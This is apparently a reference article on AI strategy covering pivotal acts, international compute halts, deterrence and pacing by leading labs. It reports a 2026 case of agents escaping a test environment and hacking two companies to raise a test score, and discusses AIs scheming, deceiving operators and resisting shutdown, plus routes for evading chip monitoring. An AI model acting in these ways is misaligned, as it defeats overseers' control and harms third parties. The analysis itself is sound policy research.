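In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he rejects the conclusion that the first project should forcibly shut down the rest, whether by hacking, destroying hardware, running automated media campaigns or making threats.

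His main objection is that the harm begins years before anyone can carry out the act. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies. These people will cooperate poorly with outsiders and, as the team grows, come to distrust each other. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Employees who leave will tell others about the plan. Other laboratories will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will race to build a powerful system first.

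A team that expects the winner to attack it will mind losing a great deal, which means a high value of the enmity parameter *e* in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. When the model has five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and *μ* is 1, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the probability of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

Critch still wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware if an AI escapes or an irresponsible state builds one unsafely, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan this. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and they can then help regulate the technology.

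In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch sketches an "AI immune system" that would combine a much more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI. Different states and companies would design, build and install the parts. Critch thinks this would be safer than a single act because the world would change piece by piece, and nobody would need to fear that one laboratory was about to change all of it.

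Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any sufficient measure would be.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that governments would act at all. He noted that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though regulators have plenty of ideas and scientists have given alarming demonstrations. AI should be even harder to regulate, he argued, because everyone understands what a plague is and there is no giant economic incentive to create one. He also complained that Critch lists the downsides of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all major governments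 to act. Wentworth thought that aiming for a unilateral act makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others react. Critch answered that those reactions could prevent the act. Neither offers much evidence about the size of these effects.

In the previous section's worked example, the best-timed attempt at a unilateral act gives a 72 percent chance of survival. Suppose a process involving many governments carries no risk of its own but takes *T* years, while the number of capable actors keeps doubling. The chance of survival is then *S*(*T*), the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe before the process is complete. It stays above 72 percent only if the process takes less than about 3.1 years. If planning a unilateral act made every actor twice as dangerous, the best attempt would give only 65 percent, and the limit for the process would rise to about 3.4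 years. If each actor is ten times less dangerous than in the example, and planning the act does no harm, the limit is about 5 years.

These figures rest on guesses, but they suggest that the speed of the process matters more than a moderate amount of provocation. They also leave out any benefit the process brings before it is finished, which understates the value of Critch's proposal. Better computer security, for instance, would help as soon as companies installed it.

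### Whether any single act has to be decisive

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in June 2022 in reply to *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that getting the whole world to refrain from building them would be very difficult. But he considers the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned systems can advance alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the danger, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Together these could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being decisive.

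Christiano's optimism depends on useful systems arriving before catastrophically dangerous ones. He expects AI to help with alignment in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI research, and to greatly speed up alignment work by the time it can. He also expects that people will be able to check much of this work, because verifying a result is far easier than producing it in almost every field. In the model, *s* would then rise just when the leader needs it to.

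Defenders of the pivotal act reply that even if progress is gradual, AI may become dangerous before it becomes useful enough to end the danger. They also object that many helpful measures together may still not end the acute risk period. Better alignment research makes careful actors safer, but somebody still has to deal with those who ignore it. This objection is a strong one against plans that leave out careless actors. But Christiano's list includes measures that would affect them, since a careless actor's system can do less damage if stronger systems have already taken the easy opportunities.

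Christiano's other objection is that a laboratory strong enough to restrict computers all over the world could also impose any political order it liked. States would correctly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates both how forcefully they would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world in secret.

Advocates answer that a project should use its power only to end the immediate danger, then leave the long-term future to a fair process that allows for moral progress. A developer that refuses to act avoids doing wrong itself, but it protects nobody from the next project. This is a good reply to the claim that doing nothing is the modest option. But it gives other states no reason to believe that the project will limit itself as promised, and their response depends on what they believe. Some people who accept that humanity needs a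 pivotal act also doubt that the companies racing to build AGI have the judgment to carry one out.

Christiano also finds it strange to prefer this route while believing that powerful AI will almost certainly destroy the world, since that requires extreme confidence that ordinary policy will fail. He thinks a large policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. This is probably the most serious problem for the argument. The harder alignment is, the worse it looks to rely on someone aligning a very powerful system quickly. A pivotal act is most attractive if alignment is hard enough that careless actors will fail but easy enough that a careful leader can succeed in a year or two.

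### How much time a successful act would buy

An act that stops every current project might not end the danger. In the comments on Critch's post, one commenter asked what the laboratory would do after melting the GPUs, when every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. To prevent this, the laboratory would need an AI that could defeat every military, and might have to become something like a world government. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to align than one that fully shares human values.

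Wentworth conceded that melting the GPUs would not be enough unless something also prevented people from making new ones. He suggested very hard-to-eradicate machines that keep destroying GPUs, or AI-driven propaganda, though he did not present these as realistic plans. This complicates the search for the easiest act, because an AI is easier to align for a short task, but whatever keeps the danger from coming back has to work for years against people who are trying to defeat it.

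The winners could also run short of time after the act succeeds. Suppose a limited AI reliably shuts down every competing project for good. Somebody must still decide what a later, far more powerful AI should aim at, and the people in charge may be under pressure to decide quickly, perhaps because factions among them are fighting over the choice. They could choose a goal that sounds fair but has a flaw that only careful study would reveal, and the AI would then pursue the flawed goal faithfully. On this view, researchers should start studying such goals now rather than wait for the quiet period that the act is supposed to create.

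Arbital's definition of a pivotal act includes events that "drastically increase the probability of a win". Stopping all rivals could do that even if a new rush followed, so an act might count as pivotal without buying ample time. Whether or not such an act counts as pivotal, Bensinger's plan to leave full value loading until later works only if the project can remove the internal pressure as well as the external one.

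### What a failed attempt costs

In the worst case, a project acts too early and causes the catastrophe it was trying to prevent, because any system powerful enough for the task can kill everyone if its alignment fails. Critch adds that an AGI might deceive its operators while it plans or carries out the intervention. They could then approve an action whose purpose they misunderstand.

A failure that leaves people alive could still make matters worse. If the project destroys some hardware but its rivals can recover, they will know such attacks are possible and have a strong reason to rush to build their own systems. States that had ignored AGI might start military programmes. The project would also find it harder to ask for cooperation afterwards, so the attempt could end the chance of a negotiated solution. If thieves obtained the system during the attempt, the followers the project meant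 to stop would have it too.

Yudkowsky would accept an attempt with close to even odds of mass death, which makes sense only if the alternatives are very bad. In the worked example, an attempt today with a 50 percent risk of killing everyone is as good as a perfectly safe solution that arrives in about 4.1 years. If each actor is ten times less dangerous, the two options are equally good when the safe solution takes about 7.3 years.

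Yudkowsky thinks that almost all the difficulty is in building a system that isn't nearly certain to kill everyone, and that a project that managed this could probably get the risk under 5 percent with only slightly more effort. If he is right, a leading project whose system still has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone should almost always wait a little longer, unless a careless competitor is about to catch up.

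## The case for stopping the spread while few can build

A pivotal act would stop rival projects that are already close to a dangerous capability. Supporters of an international halt want governments to act sooner, while only a few companies and states have the equipment to train a leading model. If a halt keeps the number of capable actors low, researchers get more time to solve alignment. But its supporters think governments can keep that number low only for a limited time, because training methods keep improving and nobody can undo the improvements.

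A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition led by the two countries, which other states would join in return for benefits or under pressure.

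### The proposed limits

Barnett bases his analysis on the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Under it, states would cap the training compute of new models, move large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors monitor, and restrict research that would make the cap less effective. The draft measures hardware in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
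|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

The cap is low by current standards. GPT-4 took more than ten times as much compute to train, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, because Barnett assumes that none is catastrophically dangerous yet. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters wouldn't affect ordinary computer owners.

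Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous capability. Other proposals allow more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which set absolute caps, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls 3-fold a year, one that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 FLOP in about 6.3 years.

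The plan focuses on training because a finished model needs so few chips to run that its use is much harder to control. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, including one that can automate AI research.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make a halt harder. He rates six of them difficult to reverse and five almost impossible. Those five include algorithmic progress, the training or release of a dangerous model, a new and far more efficient way of building AI, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help.

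Algorithmic progress is hard to reverse because a government can seize chips but can't make researchers around the world forget a published technique. A trained model is hard to eliminate because copies can be hidden. Barnett thinks that developers might secretly extract weights even from hardware designed to prevent it, and that they would find this much easier than outside thieves would. A state that trained a dangerous model and then regretted it would have to accept monitoring of its chips, and its rivals could still suspect that a copy had been moved elsewhere before the monitoring began.

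A model that could obtain computers, copy itself and resist shutdown would be worse. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

The developments also reinforce each other. If many chips have owners nobody tracks, every improvement in methods becomes more dangerous because it can be used on more unmonitored hardware. Limits on human researchers lose much of their effect if companies build AI that does AI research.

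Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, or say how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal. This is reasonable if acting early has few downsides, and he expects his recommendations to have relatively few. He wants governments to find out where AI chips are, keep chip manufacturing in few places, develop ways to monitor chips, make companies report capabilities, and start talks between the United States and China. However, none of these steps slows algorithmic progress, so even if governments took all of them, a later halt might not last long.

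### How long a halt would hold

A simple example, made for this reference, shows how research affects the time until a single unmonitored cluster can train a dangerous model. Suppose training the model takes 10,000 times as much compute as the cluster can supply, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. The cluster is then enough after ln(10,000)/ln(*g*) years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* that range from 3 to 60, which give about 8 years and 2 years respectively. If a halt also limits research and lowers *g* to 1.5, the time is about 23 years. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman (2026) assumes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that methods would still improve by 50 percent a year under the treaty.

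To show what the extra time is worth for alignment, the table also gives the chance that an attempt to end the danger would succeed if made just before the halt stops working. With fast safety work, the risk of failure starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 0.5 a year, as in the earlier worked example. In the pessimistic case, it starts at 95 percent and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | The halt holds for | Success with fast safety work | Success in the pessimistic case |
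|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, attempt today | – | 50% | 5% |
| 60-fold | 2.2 years | 84% | 24% |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 93% | 36% |
| 3-fold | 8.4 years | 99% | 59% |
| 1.5-fold | about 23 years | over 99% | 90% |

If safety work is fast, even a short halt is very useful, and limits on research add little once efficiency gains are as slow as 3-fold. If alignment is hard, only a long halt makes success likely, which requires limits on research. The figures assume that nobody has a dangerous system during the halt, so waiting carries no risk, and that safety research goes as fast as it would without one. The second assumption may be too optimistic, since Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself.

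For the same reason, each year of delay shortens a halt with research limits by 2.7 years if progress is 3-fold a year, and by 5.7 years if it is 10-fold. A single discovery could also shorten the halt a lot. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would take nearly five years off the 23 years.

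The 10,000-fold gap in the example may be too large. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed for a year perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, so a 10,000-fold gap means that dangerous training takes about 5 × 10^27. That is roughly 75 times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites. If training on the scale of GPT-5 were enough to be dangerous, the gap would be only about 130-fold, and a halt with research limits would last 12 years.

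Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. States could interview these people, protect whistleblowers, and check that the training they still allow uses only approved methods. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. He also leaves the exact scope of the restrictions open. The scope matters for alignment because a better understanding of how models work can help with both safety and efficiency.

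### Hidden and smuggled chips

States have obvious reasons to cheat on an agreement. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether its parties can check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that verification is probably feasible with enough political will, but that most methods need years of development. Until then, inspectors would have to visit data centres, count chips and install cameras.

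Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If states didn't trust any method of monitoring chips enough, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the benefits of running existing models, so the halt would require a much greater sacrifice.

New chips are fairly easy to track because a handful of companies make them and the equipment they require, but existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is ten times Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips for training a leading model, though the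 untraced chips are unlikely to be in one place.

Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may leave no formal records. Barnett also warns that states may stockpile chips if they expect a ban, so a long public debate about a halt could make the problem worse.

Satellites can find only the larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities with the computing power of 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, chiefly because they need unusual cooling equipment. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s use, and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container, and even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if its owner tried to hide it. The treaty's limit is 16 H100s, so checking compliance depends mostly on knowing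 where the chips went after they left the factory.

If a cheat could hide 10,000 H100s instead of 16, the gap in the example would shrink from 10,000-fold to 16-fold. Even with research limits, the halt would then last less than seven years. Tracking chips is therefore about as important as limiting research, and it is easier to start now. Barnett wants new chips to keep working only if they confirm their location, and he would encourage small buyers to rent computing power online instead of owning the hardware.

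### Training spread over many small sites

The chips in a large training run normally sit close together and exchange data constantly. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites occasionally combine their results over an ordinary internet connection. A developer could try to evade the treaty by using many sites that are each too small to need registration.

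Rahman simulated such a network and found that it could exceed the compute thresholds in every existing or proposed rule, though it would cost more than training in one place. This is a large extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind used about a hundredth of the compute he expects to be feasible. In the example above, 100 clusters that lost nothing to slow connections would halve the length of every halt in the table. Real networks lose some efficiency, and the loss tends to grow with the number of sites.

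The draft treaty already prohibited such networks, but inspectors who found one small site might have been unable to prove it was part of a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change that would also require owners to register any cluster with more fast memory than 16 H100s, even if its computing power is below the limit. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and any technician could report the operation.

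MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a distributed network would stay secret. That judgement depends on states finding nearly all existing chips when the treaty begins. A distributed network needs more chips than a single data centre, so good chip tracking makes it much harder to build unless a large stockpile stays hidden.

### Who would control the halt

A regime that monitors computing facilities and tracks researchers gives governments a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could abuse it, but argue that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they say, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would then control the most powerful technology in the world. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit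 abuse, they suggest defining the new powers narrowly and having several states control them.

This reply is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon. Those who don't would see the treaty as creating new surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come. The proposed structure is also far from democratic. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, so most countries would have to follow rules they had little part in writing.

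### What happens when a halt ends

Critics also worry that progress would accumulate during a halt and that developers would exploit it as soon as the halt ended. Suppose a treaty collapses after ten years during which efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year. Methods would then be about 58 times as efficient as at the start, a gain that would take 3.7 years at a rate of 3-fold a year. Developers could use all of it within months, along with any better chips that manufacturers had designed in the meantime. The halt would still have delayed the danger by up to six years, but safety researchers would have little time to study the intermediate systems.

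A planned end to the halt could be much slower. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had years of proven success and broadly agreed on methods that work. Other conditions might include strong controls on misuse and a single project that develops AI cautiously under global monitoring. If governments kept to such conditions, ending the halt wouldn't start a new race.

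A sudden collapse is harder to prevent because the treaty lets states keep their chips. A government that abandoned the treaty could quickly start a large training run, leaving others little time to respond. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, such a government might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but most current uses of AI would also end. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version partly because states are more likely to accept it.

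### Deterrence between great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also supports stopping the spread, but it rejects a moratorium. It argues that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, that each side would carry on because it suspected the other of working in secret, and that a treaty with no threat of force behind it would fail.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the great powers keep developing AI but deter each other from using it to seize dominance. If one state starts a project that could give it control over the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals sabotage the project. They could start with spying and hidden tampering, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compares it to nuclear deterrence. The threat of sabotage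 is also an argument against the pivotal act, since rivals would have strong reason to attack a project that planned one.

Deterrence doesn't work well on terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deny them the technology altogether. States would track AI chips as carefully as enriched uranium, help companies protect their weights, and agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Chips could estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. They don't propose security strict enough to keep great powers from stealing each other's models, because it would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

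This approach needs no long treaty negotiations, but it relies on the same concentration of hardware as the halt does. States can sabotage a project only if they can find it, and Hendrycks and colleagues assume that satellites easily reveal undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten's results support this only for large ones. As the compute needed falls, projects become easier to hide, and terrorists need fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development is less centralised, but they call this speculative.

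The two plans also overlap. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but they allow for stronger measures to disrupt a rogue project, and Barnett says military force might be necessary in extreme cases. The main difference is that a treaty defines in advance what is forbidden and lets inspectors check, while under deterrence each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. A mistaken attack is therefore more likely under deterrence, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some inspections. They also don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

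### What governments had done by December 2026

Some governments already use compute thresholds, but mainly to make developers more transparent. According to Rahman, the European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26 FLOP. From October 2023 until January 2025, a United States executive order required developers to report the largest training runs. None of these rules stops anyone from training a larger model.

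*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on advanced AI. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also announce a channel for discussing AI incidents. Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

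At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington has nevertheless licensed some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200.

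These steps fit Barnett's advice to start talking early, but none caps training or restricts research. VOA reports that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but may do so if they come to believe the alternative is a race to catastrophe.

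## The case for spending the leaders' margin on safety

Governments may never agree to a halt, and a pivotal act needs an AI that can overpower every other project. A more moderate plan requires less from both governments and AI. If a company that takes the danger seriously reaches a new capability some months before its less careful rivals, it can pause for most of those months to work on safety and still be slightly ahead when it resumes. Its lead is the time it has for alignment, so the plan works only if the lead is long enough to do the necessary safety work.

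*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by the political will behind them, which largely determines how much time they provide. In the worked example of waiting and acting, safety work takes 4.6 years to reduce the risk of a failed attempt from 50 percent to 5 percent. The last column of the table, calculated for this reference, shows how fast the work must go, relative to the rate in that example, to achieve the same reduction in the time each plan provides.

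| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work | Speed needed to reach 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | 0.5 times |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 1.5 to 4.6 times |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | 6 to 28 times |

Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and almost no support for slowing down. The moderate position mostly concerns Plan C. A company with two to nine months to spend on safety can't do years of research by ordinary means, so it has to get its AI to do much of the work.

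### How a company would spend its lead

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough but detailed draft of such a plan. It is meant for a responsible company whose rivals will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. At first the company keeps developing AI, because its systems are too weak to threaten humanity or to help much with safety research. Once AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold, the systems can do valuable safety work, but they may also be capable of scheming, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

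The company keeps improving its systems anyway. By default, it stops when they are capable enough that they could take over both AI research and safety research if people could trust them. It then uses most of its lead to make them more trustworthy and better at safety work, without making them more capable in general. After that, it hands over to the AIs, which develop their own successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. They also need time to be careful, so the company has to leave them part of the lead.

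Stopping this late is risky, but a month of lead is more useful near the end. Better AI gets more research done in that month, and researchers can study the kind of system they are worried about. Suppose a company has a six-month lead, and AI speeds up safety research 3-fold at an early stopping point and 10-fold at a later one. The company gets the equivalent of 18 months of ordinary research if it stops early and 60 months if it stops late. In the worked example, the early stop lowers the risk of failure from 50 to 24 percent, and the late stop lowers it to 4 percent. With these guesses, stopping late is better as long as continuing to the later point adds less than about a 20 percent risk of losing control before the company gets there.

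The roadmap also describes cases in which a company should slow down sooner. The company may be unable to control its systems for that long, or its lead may be large enough for more than one pause. Poor security can also mean that the leader loses little of its lead by slowing down early, because a follower that advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods slows down whenever the leader does.

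A company might instead go further before it stops, hoping that smarter AI would do the safety work faster. According to the roadmap, this probably wouldn't help much, because people would have to hold the AI back until they understood its work well enough to check it.

The careless followers will still be there after the handover. If alignment methods require few extra resources, the leader can share them freely, and the followers will probably adopt them. Otherwise, the leader's AIs would have to stay far ahead of everyone, get governments to restrict the followers, or sabotage them. Sabotage on that scale would be a pivotal act, so the plan can still involve one.

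The company can also use its AI to gain more time. The roadmap suggests that AI could design ways to verify an international agreement, search for secret projects, and produce demonstrations that persuade governments to slow AI development. A company with a lead of a few months could therefore move from Plan C to Plan B or A.

If handing over looks too dangerous, the company could stop improving its systems and let others overtake it. It would put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever ends up in front. This would show governments that the company was serious, but according to the roadmap, chief executives would almost certainly refuse. The company could also try to build working copies of human brains in software, so that people could think at AI speed. One author guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and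 an enormous budget, so this option is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

The authors have little confidence in the plan as a whole. They say its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, and they recommend it only if nobody provides more time. They also expect real companies to do worse, by raising capabilities too quickly and gradually letting AI take over decisions without ever choosing to hand them over.

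### The proposals to pace development

Several people have proposed that the leading companies slow down together, which would give them more time than any one company has alone. The idea gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents had hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later suggested that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

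A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement, reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and said it expects that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

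Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be better off if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

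In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about aligning later systems. Today's models are capable enough to go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to run companies more carefully, test models more thoroughly, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

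A year or two is longer than any single company's lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months. Amodei therefore proposes three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators about the same access as employees, so the evaluators can check what the company does. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with China.

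If the leading American companies slow down together, the relevant margin is their joint lead over the first serious competitor outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate this lead at about six months. Amodei would protect it by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and by making American models harder to steal or copy. Even so, a slowdown of a year or two would probably need China's cooperation or a much larger American lead.

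The companies also need government support because, as Amodei notes, some agreements between them would be legally difficult. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the proposal, but that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes pacing, risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. To enforce the speed limit, the government would make a company wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build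 advanced AI first.

### What companies have given up so far

A company's lead already affects how cautious it promises to be. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead. This fits the moderate position, because a company that is level with its rivals has no lead to spend on safety. But the commitment then lapses when the race is closest, which is probably when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

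Anthropic says it has given up part of its lead before. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had likely lost much of a several-month lead.

Most of the pauses in 2026 were shorter. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its model training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve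 future ones, much shorter than the period Amodei recommends for everyone.

These pauses delay dangerous capabilities by less than their own length. Using a model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week postponement of training delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

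The 14-day waiting period does more if Anthropic keeps applying it as AI research accelerates. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland warns that these estimates are very uncertain.

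At the speed of safety work in the worked example, a three-day delay removes less than half a percent of the risk of a failed attempt, a four-week delay about 4 percent, and a five-month delay about 19 percent. These figures leave out what the company does with its staff during the delay, such as fixing security holes, which can protect its lead from theft.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if it takes six more generations of models to reach the capability level he fears, an assumption he considers optimistic, six such waits add up to only twelve weeks. He compares Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

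Outsiders also can't easily verify a company's pauses. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the delay. But Anthropic also mentioned a training delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that the company did postpone something.

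Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Most other safety commitments also depend on companies choosing to keep them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary.

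### Whether months are enough

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, two months of work would lower the risk in the worked example from 50 to 42 percent, and nine months would lower it to 24 percent. To lower it to 5 percent in nine months, AI would have to make safety research about six times as fast. METR's finding is about capabilities, and safety research may speed up less because its results are often harder to check.

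Faster research can also shorten the lead. Suppose a follower is six months behind at its usual speed, and AI triples the speed of both the follower's research and the leader's safety work. The follower now catches up in two months, so the leader gets no more safety work done than it would have without AI. The leader benefits only if its AI is better than the follower's, or if it uses AI more effectively for safety than the follower uses it to catch up. It therefore has good reason to keep its strongest systems private and its weights secure while it does this work.

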